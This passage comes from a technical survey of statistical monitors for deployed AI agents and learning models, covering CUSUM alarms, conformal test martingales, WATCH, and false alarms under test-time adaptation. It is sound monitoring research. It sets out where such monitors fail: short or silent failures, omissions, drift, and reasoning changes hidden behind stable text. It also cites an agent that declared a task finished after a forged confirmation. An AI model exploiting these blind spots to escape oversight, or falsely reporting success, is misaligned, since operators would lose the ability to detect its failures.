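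Kumar and colleagues also tried replacing the CUSUM with a test martingale that bets on conformal p-values, which here rank how unusual each step looks compared with steps from successful runs. At α = 0.10, the martingale flagged 9.7% of successful runs. It raised alarms earlier than CURA but caught fewer failures. Ville's inequality applies only if each bet is fair given the earlier steps, which is hard to ensure when neighbouring steps resemble each other. Learn-then-Test avoids this problem by treating a whole run as one observation.

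The researchers then used the alarm to call in a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which could correct the agent or order a new plan. They reran 70 of the failed tasks with the threshold for α = 0.20. The alarm went off on 38 of them, and the agent solved 23 of the 70. Giving all 70 to a stronger planner from the start also solved 23. Variation between reruns could explain about 13 of the recoveries in each case. False alarms also did some harm, as eight of the 46 successful runs that the alarm had flagged failed when repeated. Overall, the number of solved tasks rose from 290 to 305. Stopping flagged runs instead, with a threshold that flagged 10% of successes, would have saved 28% of output tokens but cut the share of solved tasks from 80% to 72%.

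### Short and quiet failures

CURA detected 30 failures at α = 0.10. Of these, 17 were in tasks involving several applications, where it caught 61% of failures. It caught two of nine browser failures and none of the five in media-player and document tasks. Five is a small sample, but the missed runs typically ended quickly, with little repetition, which plausibly explains the misses because a CUSUM needs several bad steps to reach its threshold.

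*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) contains an example of such a failure. An agent returned a purchase on a shopping site, received a forged confirmation and declared the task finished at step 5 without checking the order. Omissions are just as hard to see because a run with a missing action still looks like ordinary text and tool use (*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, 2026).

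Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, measured the effect of run length with a similar CUSUM monitor, also fitted only to healthy runs. On other researchers' agent runs, it detected 51% of the failures that continued for at least nine steps after the first error, and none of those that ended within three steps of it. Because 61% of the failures ended that quickly, the monitor detected only 5% of all failures.

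Checking the agent's final claim can catch some of these cases. In a different set of runs, Dubey used the results returned by the agent's tools to recompute the total it had reported. This caught 60% of failures, with no false alarms on 63 healthy runs. Also checking that the agent had made every required tool call raised the figure to 96%. The statistical monitor caught 54%, with false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. Checking the agent's claim this way works only when the task has a result that a program can verify.

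A run can also fail while looking entirely successful. In one document-editing task, the planner made wrong assumptions about the required style, and the executor followed the plan correctly. The result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. With the right content in the plan, the same executor scored 0.99. Nothing in the executor's behaviour distinguished the two runs, so the assumption that the run behaves like a successful one was true in both.

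All of these detection rates concern agents that were not trying to avoid the monitor.

### When the agent changes

CURA's false-alarm guarantee, like E-valuator's, no longer holds if successful runs change. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the planner with a stronger model and kept the same threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. A monitor that started at 6.6% would rise to about 20%, twice the promised limit. The signals still carried some information about failure, with an AUC of 0.72, but the old threshold was no longer right for them.

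Dubey found a larger effect when he calibrated his monitor on one small language model and used it on another, with the same tasks and tools. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked failures no better than chance. After he recalibrated it on the second model's own healthy runs, its AUC was 0.89. New tasks can also push the false-alarm rate above its limit, even if the model stays the same. In the experiments where Podolinsky and colleagues could certify a threshold, the rate always stayed within the limit on familiar tasks, but on unseen tasks it did so in only 40% to 86% of the experiments, depending on the target.

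After any such change, the operator has no guarantee until there are enough new successful runs to recalibrate the monitor. Updating the threshold continuously may shorten this gap. In simulation, the robot monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* had false-alarm rates of 8% to 9% when it learned from successes only, while an existing monitor with a fixed threshold had rates of up to 23%. But the updated monitor's rate rose to between 19% and 37% under compound drift, when failures became frequent.

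## Checking that a distribution stays the same: conformal test martingales

The budget proof for the refund agent also assumes that the agent's mix of actions stays the same as in testing. The supplier has promised no number for this mix, and nobody can write down the probability of every sequence of look-ups, payments and refusals, so the null hypothesis is only that each new episode (one customer's request, from the first message to the last action) comes from the same unknown distribution as the episodes before it. A conformal test martingale tests this by ranking each new episode by how strange it is compared with the earlier ones, and betting that the ranks will not be evenly spread.

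Conformal test martingales date from 2003. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) proposed running them alongside a deployed prediction model to show when the data have changed and the model needs retraining.

### From an episode to a p-value

Observations are exchangeable if every reordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. Exchangeable observations need not be independent, but by de Finetti's theorem every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent and identically distributed sequences. For example, suppose the supplier tosses a coin on launch day to choose between two versions of the agent and never switches afterwards. The episodes are then exchangeable but not independent, because the first few help predict the rest.

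The test needs a nonconformity score, a number that is higher for stranger observations. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) uses a general-purpose score, the average distance from an observation to the nearest examples in a fixed training set. For an agent, action frequencies are a natural starting point. According to *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), two separately developed frameworks for monitoring agents both use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure drift in tool use.

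Suppose the engineers compute the average action profile over a separate set of test runs and use it as a reference. The score of an episode is then the divergence of its action profile from the reference. This divergence is the sum of q ln(q/p) over the four kinds of action, where q is the action's share in the episode and p is its share in the reference.

| | Look-ups | Payments | Refusals | Hand-overs | Score |
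| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference profile | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | |
| Episode with 3 look-ups, 1 payment, 1 refusal | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0.14 |
| Episode with 1 look-up, 3 payments, 1 hand-over | 20% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0.58 |

The conformal p-value of episode n is the randomised rank of its score a(n) among the first n scores:

p(n) = (number of scores above a(n) + u × number of scores equal to a(n)) / n.

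Both counts run over episodes 1 to n, so the second is at least 1, and u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. If four of the first hundred episodes score above 0.58 and only the new one scores exactly 0.58, its p-value is (4 + u)/100, which is between 0.04 and 0.05. Short episodes have few possible profiles, so ties are common. If nine earlier episodes also scored 0.58, the p-value would be (4 + 10u)/100, which is between 0.04 and 0.14. A small p-value means the episode is strange. Vovk and colleagues instead score how ordinary an observation is, so they reverse the inequality.

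Under exchangeability, the p-values are independent and uniform on [0,1], whatever the distribution of the episodes. If the first n scores are given in random order, each is equally likely to belong to episode n. The rank of episode n's score is therefore equally likely to be any of the n places, and u spreads p(n) evenly over the interval for that rank. This makes p(n) uniform whatever the scores are. Learning which score came last leaves the other n − 1 in random order, so p(n − 1) is uniform too, whatever p(n) was, and the same argument applies back to the first episode. The argument requires a score that treats all n episodes alike, a condition that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) includes in its theorem. Scoring episodes against a reference profile from separate runs meets this condition.

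### Betting on the p-values

Because the p-values are uniform under the null hypothesis, a gambler can bet against that without knowing anything about the agent. Vovk and colleagues use bets that pay

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

per unit staked. A uniform p averages 0.5, so the payoff averages exactly 1. With ε = −1 the gambler bets on small p-values, with ε = 1 on large ones, and with ε = 0 she keeps her money. Her wealth after n episodes is the product of the payoffs, which is a test martingale, so by Ville's inequality it reaches 100 with probability at most 1% if nothing changes.

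If every p-value is 0.05 and ε = −1, each episode multiplies her wealth by 1.45. She has about 86 units after 12 episodes and about 125 after 13, so the alarm comes at the thirteenth. Real p-values vary much more. If a change lowers their average only to 0.4, with small values steadily more common than large ones, the same bet takes about 75 episodes to raise the alarm. If nothing changes, the bet loses an average of about 0.045 in log-wealth per episode, which typically leaves her with less than 10⁻¹⁸ units after a thousand episodes.

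The gambler doesn't know when a change will come or in which direction it will push the p-values. The Simple Jumper of Vovk and colleagues therefore splits her unit of money equally among three accounts, with ε = −1, 0 and 1. Before each observation, it takes 1% of the money in every account and divides the total equally among the three. The account with ε = 0 places no bets, which protects its money from betting losses while nothing changes, and the transfers keep the other two from running out. If large p-values become common after a period of small ones, the money soon moves to the account that is winning.

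Linear bets are cautious. With ε = −1, the payoff is never more than 1.5 times the stake, so one unit needs at least 12 steps to reach 100, even if every episode is extreme. The simulations in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) use the bet 0.15 × p^(−0.85) instead. It multiplies the stake by about 1.9 at p = 0.05 and 53 at p = 0.001, but loses almost three quarters of it at p = 0.5.

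Some changes also leave the average p-value at 0.5. If the agent starts handling half of its requests very oddly and the other half very typically, the p-values gather near 0 and 1, and the linear bets gain nothing. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) replaces p − 0.5 with polynomials of higher degree. The quadratic one, 6p² − 6p + 1, is positive near 0 and 1 and negative in the middle, so a gambler can use it to bet on this pattern.

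### Whole episodes or single actions

A gambler can make money from dependence between p-values as well as from a change in their distribution, as Hallberg Szabadváry notes. This is the main reason to score whole episodes rather than single actions, since each action in an episode depends on the one before. For example, an agent might always alternate between looking something up and paying, while a monitor treats each action as an observation and gives payments the higher score. Payments would then have p-values below about 0.5, and look-ups would have p-values above it. A gambler who noticed the pattern could switch between ε = −1 and ε = 1 and reach a capital of 100 in a little over 20 actions, even though the agent hadn't changed. The test would correctly reject the exchangeability of single actions, but the proof doesn't assume it.

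Episodes that concern different customers come much closer to satisfying the assumption. The sequence of episodes can still violate it, for example if one customer opens five episodes about the same parcel or if weekend requests differ from weekday ones. The shop could then treat all of one customer's episodes, or a whole week, as a single observation. Larger units are more likely to satisfy the assumption, but there are fewer of them, so an alarm takes longer in calendar time.

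### The score decides which changes are visible

Vovk and colleagues tested their scheme by training models to predict the quality ratings of white wines, running the martingale over 1,000 more white wines, and then switching to red ones. For scores based on prediction error, the table gives the median number of red wines before the martingale's wealth passed 100.

| Score | Random forest | Nearest neighbour | Neural network | Support vector regression |
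| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error with its sign | 70 | 92 | 55 | 156 |
| Size of the error only | 222 | 192 | 88 | 720 |

Discarding the sign slowed detection for every model, in one case by more than a factor of four. The fastest score was the distance from a wine's chemical properties to those of the nearest wine in the training set. It did not use the ratings, and it detected the change after only 29 red wines.

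Bhattacharyya and Ramdas make this precise. The best possible growth rate of the gambler's wealth is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before the change. Replacing each observation with a score can lower this rate but never raise it, and the rate stays the same only if the score determines the likelihood ratio between the two distributions. A score can also hide the change completely. Suppose the refund agent used to pay 30% of requests and refuse 20%, and now pays 40% and refuses 10%. A score that counts both outcomes as "resolved" has the same distribution before and after, so the gambler cannot expect to gain by betting on it.

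Monitoring the action profile can miss a change in the agent's reasoning. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications, but for different reasons that someone could exploit with carefully written applications. The paper proposes also monitoring the agent's stated reasoning, but concedes that stable reasoning text doesn't prove that the hidden reasoning is unchanged.

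Using several scores helps detect different kinds of change. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) runs one martingale on the labels and another on p-values that compare each observation only with others of the same label. For the refund agent, the first could detect a rise in the share of paid requests, and the second a change in how the agent behaves before it pays. If the random numbers that break ties are independent, the product of the two martingales is also a valid test of exchangeability. The operator can also average several martingales, one for each score.

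### How the signal fades

Each new episode joins the set that later ones are ranked against. After a change, the changed episodes gradually fill this set, so new ones stop ranking as unusual. Vovk (2021), in *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, studied the simplest case, in which a yes-or-no event, such as an episode containing a payment, has probability 10% for 5,000 observations and 40% for the next 5,000.

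Immediately after the change, 10% of the reference episodes contain a payment. The best bet then pays 0.4/0.1 = 4 on a payment and 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67 otherwise, and log-wealth grows by 0.31 per episode on average. After 5,000 changed episodes, 25% of the reference episodes contain a payment. The best bet now pays 1.6 or 0.8, and growth has fallen to 0.054, about a sixth of its initial rate. With 5,000 normal episodes to start from, this slowdown hardly matters. In Vovk's simulation, the best conformal martingale finished near 10^256, and one that had to estimate both rates from the data finished near 10^195.

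An early change is harder to detect. If the change comes after T episodes, even the best bets can win an average log-wealth of only T times the divergence of the old distribution from the new one, however long the run. Here that is 0.226 × T. For a change after episode 20, the average is about 4.5, just short of the ln 100 ≈ 4.6 that the gambler needs.

Better bets can't solve this. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no test with a limited false-alarm probability under every distribution is guaranteed to detect every change that occurs at a fixed time. If the distribution changes after episode 20, only the first 20 episodes distinguish the run from one that always followed the new distribution, and waiting doesn't add to them. However, the shop can run the martingale over its test episodes first. With 1,000 test episodes, a change on launch day comes at T = 1,000 instead of T = 0.

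Another remedy is to rank every new episode against the same fixed calibration set. The changed episodes then never enter the reference set, but the p-values are no longer independent. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, worked out exactly how they depend on one another. The n calibration scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. The first new score is equally likely to land in any gap. A gap that has already caught some new scores is probably a wide one, so it is more likely to catch the next. If k of the t − 1 earlier ones landed in a given gap, the probability that score t does so is

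(1 + k)/(n + t).

With nine calibration episodes, the chance that the first new episode is stranger than all nine is 1/10. If it is, the chance that the second is also stranger than all nine is 2/11, and if both are, the chance for the third is 3/12. The probability of three in a row is therefore 1/220. Treating the ranks as independent would give 1/1,000, which overstates the evidence more than fourfold. Kuang and Xia's gambler bets against the corrected probabilities, so Ville's inequality holds for any number of calibration episodes.

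They compared their test with conditional conformal test martingales, which Shaer and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2026. These also keep the calibration set fixed but use a confidence band to allow for its sampling error. In every simulated setting taken from Shaer and colleagues, Kuang and Xia's test reached 80% detection sooner. In their basic version, the gambler bets on whether new scores rank high or low, so she gains nothing when a distribution spreads out equally on both sides. In a second version, she bets on whether ranks lie near the middle or in the tails, and she can split her money between the two bets. The limit on detecting early changes remains, because a small calibration set caps the power of every test that works for all distributions.

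### Changed is not the same as harmful

An agent that has failed on 5% of its tasks since the first test run, and continues to do so, produces exchangeable episodes, so a conformal martingale will probably never raise an alarm. The lack of an alarm is not evidence that the agent performs well. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried such martingales on a classifier that became less accurate when the proportions of the classes changed. If the harmful proportions were present from the start, the martingales didn't grow. If the change came early in deployment, the martingales detected it in only a small fraction of the runs, although accuracy had dropped by more than 10%.

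The opposite mistake is to raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as a rise in requests about shoes. Any shift in the overall share of payments is relevant if the proof requires that share to stay the same. But if the proof requires only that the agent treat a given kind of request as it did in testing, an alarm about extra shoe requests wastes the operator's time.

### WATCH: allowing for a change in the inputs

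*WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the inputs, from concept shift, a change in how outputs depend on the inputs. Its example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An influx of young adults is a mild covariate shift, because the training data contain many of them and their risk is easy to predict. Patients much older than any in the training data are an extreme covariate shift. A new microbe that is unusually dangerous to children is a concept shift. The method should adapt to the young adults and raise an alarm in the other two cases.

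It does this by giving earlier observations unequal weights. Where the ordinary p-value counts each of them as 1/n, the weighted one is

p(n) = sum over i of w(i) × (1 if a(i) > a(n), u if a(i) = a(n), 0 otherwise),

with weights that add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to how many times more common that kind of input is now than it was before.

Suppose 25 of 100 reference episodes concern shoes, and shoes now make up half of all requests. Each shoe episode then counts double, and every other episode counts as two thirds. If eight shoe episodes and two others are stranger than a new episode, its ordinary p-value is about 0.10 and its weighted p-value about 0.17. Shoe requests may take more steps, so a rise in their number would lower the unweighted p-values. With the right weights, the p-values are uniform again as long as the agent handles shoe requests as it used to.

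WATCH computes the weights, and keeps updating them, from the probabilities given by a classifier trained to tell new inputs from old ones. It freezes the reference set and starts training this classifier when a second martingale passes a set level. The second martingale uses only the inputs and scores each by its distance to its nearest neighbours. If the main martingale still raises an alarm, growth in both martingales suggests that the inputs are too unusual to adapt to, while growth in the main one alone suggests concept shift. This diagnosis can be wrong when both causes occur together, for example when the shop starts selling furniture and changes its refund policy on the same day. It also does not identify the faulty component. Xie points out that drift in a language-model system can arise in the model, its retrieval system, its tools, the feedback from users or the prompts.

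Prinster and colleagues tested the adaptation on a survey of medical spending, with a harmless covariate shift after 500 of 3,000 test observations. The model gave ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After the shift, the ordinary ranges contained it more often than before, yet the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed its ranges, kept to the 90% target and raised no alarm.

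One image test varied how many pictures had altered brightness and by how much. When fewer than half of the pictures were slightly altered, the ordinary martingale soon raised an alarm, but WATCH didn't. When 60% were moderately altered, WATCH's wealth rose but stayed below the threshold. WATCH raised an alarm when 70% of the pictures had the strongest alteration.

They measured the average delay in detecting harmful concept shifts on three datasets, allowing a false-alarm probability of 1%. The last column gives the delay for the faster of two versions of Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test, which monitors how often the model's ranges miss the true value.

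| Dataset | WATCH | Ordinary conformal martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 475 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The weights reduce needless alarms without making detection faster or much slower. The large gap between the conformal methods and the last column needs careful interpretation, because the two kinds of test detect different things. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test must establish that errors have become more frequent, whereas a conformal martingale responds to any change in the size of the errors, including one that the operator would tolerate. The gap also nearly disappears when all the methods control the average run length instead. With an average run length of 20,000, WATCH took 102, 156 and 143 observations, and an online version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method took 111, 154 and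 193.

WATCH's false-alarm guarantee requires the estimated weights to be right, so an alarm can also mean that the classifier estimated them badly. Prinster and colleagues leave the effect of approximate weights to future work. The guarantee also requires that each observation not depend on the order of earlier values, though it may depend on which values came earlier. The first four versions of the paper omitted this condition. Using Claude Opus 5 to review the theory during a revision led the researchers to this gap in the main theorem. They then published a counterexample with three observations, in which every p-value is uniform but two of them depend on each other. The covariate shifts in the experiments meet the corrected theorem's condition, so the reported results stand.

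An agent that remembers recent episodes could easily violate it, because its next action may depend on those episodes. An agent that keeps learning can also alter its own p-values. Prinster and colleagues name AI agents as a future application. For the refund agent, the request would be the input and the action profile the output, so the method would need no human labels. It would, however, need a classifier that can tell this month's requests from last month's and give accurate probabilities, which is harder for free text than for a table of measurements.

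### Changes after a long quiet period

Like the gambler who bet on a failure rate, a conformal gambler who started at launch must win back what she lost before the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay in detecting the change can grow in proportion to the length of the period before it, even if she bets on exactly the new distribution. In their example, she loses 0.041 in log-wealth per observation before the change and gains at most about as much per observation after it. If the change comes after 10,000 observations, she therefore typically needs at least another 10,000 to detect it.

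CUSUM-type restarts are the usual remedy, and Vovk and colleagues used them. They don't always suffice when the gambler spreads her money over several bets. By the time the distribution changes, almost all of her money may be in the bet that lost least before the change, and that bet can be the wrong one afterwards. A restart resets her total but doesn't restore the original split between the bets. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas construct cases in which the detection delay then grows with the square root of the average run length instead of its logarithm.

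The solution is to open a new set of bets at every step. The method also learns what to bet on by keeping a histogram of recent ranks. Before each new observation, it reorders the possible ranks so that recently common ones count as high. The reordering uses only earlier ranks, so the p-values stay uniform if the distribution has not changed. After a change, the method can concentrate on increasing patterns, whatever the change originally looked like.

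When the change comes at time T, the delay is then, to first order,

(ln T)/D

under a limit on the false-alarm probability, where D is the divergence of the new distribution from the old. With an average run length of A, it is (ln A)/D, the same as for a CUSUM that knows both distributions. No method can do better to first order. In the example above, D is also about 0.041, so the formula gives about 230 observations for T = 10,000, against the original gambler's 10,000 or more.

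The theorem requires independent observations whose distribution changes once, from one fixed distribution to another, with a finite divergence between them. The change must also come late. When the average run length is limited, T must be much larger than ln A and much smaller than A. D is the divergence of the raw observations only if the score loses no information. In simulations with normally distributed observations whose mean rose by 1.2 standard deviations, the restarted method detected the latest change tested about 350 times faster than the ordinary martingale. But those simulations used a fixed bet, so they don't show how well the learning step works at practical sample sizes.

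*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) adds restarts to the conditional martingales of Shaer and colleagues. The gambler ranks each score against a fixed calibration set and pays a tax on every bet, equal to the size of the bet times the width of a confidence band around the calibration ranks. Cash isn't taxed, and at every step a new share of it is moved into betting, so the share that starts just after the change hasn't lost anything.

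Because of the tax, she can win only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than the width of the band. The simplest band has width √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of calibration episodes and δ is the probability that the band is wrong. For δ = 5%, the width is 0.043 with 1,000 episodes and 0.136 with 100. A change that moves the average p-value to 0.4 is therefore detectable with 1,000 episodes, but with 100 no constant bet can win from it. An error in the band can also cause a false alarm, so if α and δ are both 5%, the total probability of a false alarm is at most 9.75%.

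In a simulation with 1,000 calibration scores, the new scores rose by one standard deviation. The older conditional martingale needed a median of 24 observations to detect the change when it came immediately, and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. In the later case, the restarted version was 2.0 to 4.2 times faster, depending on the type of change. Liu and colleagues then monitored an image classifier's uncertainty about each picture, which requires no labels. After 8,000 clean pictures, the restarted monitor needed a median of 51 corrupted pictures to raise an alarm, while the older one needed 245. The theory assumes a single lasting change, although the experiments also included gradual drift.

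Liu and colleagues also prove that the logarithmic delay is unavoidable. A test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm must require stronger evidence as time passes, even if it is given both distributions. For a change with D = 0.041, extending the quiet period from 10,000 episodes to 180,000, about a year's work for the refund agent, adds only about 70 episodes to the delay.

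## When the monitored system keeps learning: false alarms in test-time adaptation

A conformal martingale assumes that new scores come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. If the monitored system keeps learning, its scores can change even when the data don't. This happens in test-time adaptation, where a deployed model updates its parameters on incoming data to adapt to new conditions without full retraining. Because an update can also make the model worse, engineers want to monitor it, and the most convenient signal is the one that already drives the updates.

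Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) combined the two in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*. Their method ranks a classifier's uncertainty about each new input among its uncertainties on a fixed set of familiar inputs, and places the same linear bets on the rank as Vovk and colleagues did. It uses the bet to set a target for the classifier's uncertainty and updates the classifier towards it. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Premise Is the Problem* whether the false-alarm guarantee still holds when the same scores both guide and monitor a model.

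### A forecaster that learns from its own errors

Suppose the shop forecasts the number of refund requests in each of the next 96 hours, and issues a new forecast every hour. A frozen model makes the forecast, and a small adapter corrects it with a slope and an intercept for each hour ahead. When the true numbers arrive, the adapter adjusts these corrections and its noise estimate, which is the squared error it expects. The monitor's score is

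s = sum over the 96 hours of (squared error / expected squared error),

which averages 96 if the expectations are right. The monitor turns each score into a conformal p-value by ranking it among the last 250, and bets on small p-values. When its wealth reaches 20, it raises an alarm, resets its wealth to 1 and makes the adapter learn faster for 50 steps.

Han and colleagues tested an adapter of this design, a Kalman filter, with three frozen forecasting models (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5). They used five public data streams of about 13,000 to 52,000 steps: two of oil temperatures in electrical transformers, and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. With three random seeds, each version of the monitor had 45 runs on data that the researchers had not corrupted. Three versions raised alarms in all 135 of their runs, between 18 and 1,340 times per run. In these runs the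 adapter saw all 96 true values immediately, which is impossible in practice, but making it wait 96 steps for them didn't stop the alarms.

This monitor has no proven guarantee because it uses a sliding window and resets. The researchers therefore replayed saved scores through a standard conformal martingale, which keeps every earlier score and never resets. It raised an alarm in all 180 runs. If the scores were exchangeable, the expected number of runs with an alarm would be at most 9, by Ville's inequality.

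These counts don't yet show that the alarms were false, because weather and traffic do change, and a conformal martingale is supposed to detect such changes. To find the cause of the alarms, Han and colleagues needed data that they knew had not changed.

### An alarm caused by learning alone

The simulation consisted of 60 runs of 20,000 steps each, with random noise of constant size around a known pattern. The monitor raised 33 to 42 alarms in each run, and the first always came within 67 steps.

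After a 500-step warm-up, the adapter's noise estimate is still about three times too high, 0.0079 instead of 0.0025. The scores are divided by this estimate, so they average about 30 instead of 96. As the adapter learns, the estimate falls towards the true value and the scores rise towards 96, although the errors are no larger than before. Each new score therefore exceeds most of the recent ones and gets a small p-value. The gambler wins her bets, and the monitor raises an alarm even though the only change is that the adapter's noise estimate has become more accurate.

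Han and colleagues isolated this cause by running 22 versions of the simulation, changing one element of the loop at a time. Some of the results are below.

| Version | Runs with an alarm, out of 60 |
| --- | --- |
| Everything active | 60 |
| Alarms have no effect on the adapter | 60 |
| Corrections frozen, noise estimate still learning | 60 |
| Noise estimate frozen, corrections still learning | 1 |
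| Noise estimate starts at the true value | 2 |
| Warm-up of 2,000 or 5,000 steps | 0 |

They also shuffled the simulated data into random order, which makes the data exchangeable. The full system still raised alarms in all 60 runs, but it did so in only one run when the noise estimate and the adapter's other two learned settings were frozen. The adapter had made the scores non-exchangeable.

### One surprise counted 96 times

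Freezing the noise estimate didn't help on the real streams, where the monitor still raised alarms in all 45 runs. Overlapping forecasts are a large part of the problem there. Forecasts issued an hour apart share 95 of their 96 hours, so a single unexpectedly busy hour can raise 96 consecutive scores. If the hourly errors are independent, scores k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96, which is 0.99 for neighbours.

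One of the monitor's bets multiplies the stake by 0.5/√p, or about 1.58 when p is 0.1. Seven p-values of 0.1 in a row multiply the stake by about 25, enough for an alarm. With independent scores, the chance that seven given p-values are all 0.1 or lower is one in ten million. With overlapping forecasts, one low p-value makes the next six likely to be low as well, so the same surprise can multiply the stake repeatedly. A monitor that scores an agent by its failure rate over the last 100 tasks would have this problem too, because consecutive scores share 99 tasks.

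Han and colleagues ran another simulation in two forms to test the effect of overlap alone. One drew fresh noise for every forecast, and the other reused the noise wherever forecasts overlapped. The table shows how many of 60 runs raised an alarm with the standard martingale. The small ranges come from different random tie-breaks.

| Scoring | Fresh noise | Reused noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True values known, no learning | 2–3 | 58–59 |
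| Adapter learning | 1–2 | 54–55 |

Overlap is therefore enough to cause the alarms, even without a learner. On the real streams, the errors of the frozen models also raised an alarm in all 45 runs. But overlap doesn't explain all the alarms. When the researchers scored only one of the 96 hours ahead, so that no two scores shared a true value, between 21 and 90 of 90 runs still raised an alarm, depending on the hour. Real forecast errors come in clusters, and some of these alarms may reflect real changes in the data.

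### Why a higher threshold or another detector doesn't help

Han and colleagues then built CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts e-detectors from the same bets and ran them on the recorded p-values of 405 clean runs. Both detectors raised alarms in every run at thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. In 135 of these runs, the Shiryaev-Roberts detector with a threshold of 10,000 raised a median of 320 alarms per run. The runs were at most 5.2 times as long as the threshold, so a detector with a valid guarantee should have raised only a few alarms per run.

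Raising the alarm threshold doesn't make the gambler's bets fair. Once the bets favour her, her wealth grows exponentially, so a much higher threshold only delays the alarm. On the real streams, the standard martingale's wealth typically peaked above 10²⁰, and even with a threshold of 100 million, it raised an alarm in 80 of 90 runs. A bet that looks much more cautious, because it wins only on very small p-values, raised alarms in just 5 of 90 runs. But by the later part of each run, this bet had lost so much wealth that it could hardly have detected a real change promptly.

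Changing the detector also fails, because the new one receives the same scores. WATCH, which reweights earlier observations to allow for changed inputs, raised an alarm in all 180 runs, in 141 of them before the reweighting could take effect. An ordinary CUSUM with a threshold adjusted for correlated scores still raised alarms in 144 of 180 runs.

None of this contradicts Ville's inequality, which limits false alarms only if the test's assumption is true. The simulated adapter broke that assumption by learning correctly from data that never changed. An alarm from such a monitor is good evidence that the scores are not exchangeable, but it may mean only that the model is still learning. If an operator treats alarms as evidence of bad behaviour, Ville's inequality no longer limits how often the operator will be wrong.

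The misreading can do harm if the system responds to alarms automatically. Across clean and corrupted data, the adapter's forecasts diverged in 60 of 450 runs when alarms triggered the full response, and in none when the adapter ran without a monitor. Most of the damage came from one part of the response, a reset that greatly increased the adapter's uncertainty about what it had learned. With realistic feedback delays, the difference nearly disappeared (2 runs against 1).

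### Spacing out the scores or freezing the model

The simplest repair for overlap is to use only every 96th score, so that no two share an hour. Han and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee in their simulation if the scoring uses the true values, but they have no such proof for a learning adapter or for real data. On the real streams, a monitor that used every 96th score raised alarms in 10 or 11 of 45 runs instead of all 45, but mostly because it had 96 times fewer chances. With immediate feedback, alarms per score fell by only 42%. After an artificial change in the data, this monitor typically took thousands of steps to respond.

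The adapter causes part of that delay. When the researchers shifted the true values by roughly one standard deviation, the adapter adjusted to the change within 96 steps on every stream except weather, and its scores soon fell back. The frozen model's scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their normal level for at least 2,000 steps. The researchers also ran an e-detector that read every 96th score and had a threshold of 400. It detected the change within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it used the frozen model's errors, and in none when it used the adapter's. The detector raised no alarms over the same period in the matching runs without a change.

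Scoring with a frozen model is therefore useful, even though the dependence between real forecast errors still rules out a formal guarantee. It can show that the data have changed, but not whether the adapted model still forecasts well. The operator also can't tell from the alarm whether the change is real or the feedback is corrupted. With delayed feedback, switching to the frozen model's forecasts after an alarm cut the error by about 30% when the feedback was corrupted, but doubled it after a real change.

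With delayed feedback, the adapter forecast clean data worse than the frozen model in all 15 combinations of model and stream. The assumption also broke with a better adapter, ORCA, which improved the forecasts on every stream except weather. A martingale on ORCA's errors still raised an alarm in all 45 runs.

### Testing on data outside the loop

The shop could also set aside some cases for monitoring only and never let the model learn from them. *Who Drifted* (2026) does this for language models that grade other systems' answers, using a separate stream of anchor cases to detect changes in the grader. Its e-process gave false alarms in 3% of runs. It detected 97% of each of three kinds of drift on one dataset and 83% to 100% on another. Monitoring on separate data still requires a test that allows for repeated looks. A rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, used the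 same anchor cases but gave false alarms in 75% and 67% of the runs without drift.

The evidence is indirect because these experiments concern graders that drift rather than models that train on their own feedback. The separate cases also have to resemble the agent's current work. If the shop keeps replaying last year's refund requests, it may notice that the agent has forgotten how to handle them, but it won't learn how the agent handles this year's.

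### Bounding the error rate itself

A more direct solution is to drop the requirement that the scores stay exchangeable. As with the bets on a promised failure rate, Ville's inequality still holds as long as no bet favours the gambler, given the past. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses such bets to monitor a model's calibration.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, chose a null hypothesis that allows the model to change:

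average error of the adapted models so far ≤ original model's test error + tolerance.

This extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, with the same confidence bounds, to a model that keeps updating. If the data shift but the model adapts well, the null hypothesis remains true and an alarm is unlikely. The guarantee requires a bounded loss and independent data, so it would not automatically cover the overlapping forecasts.

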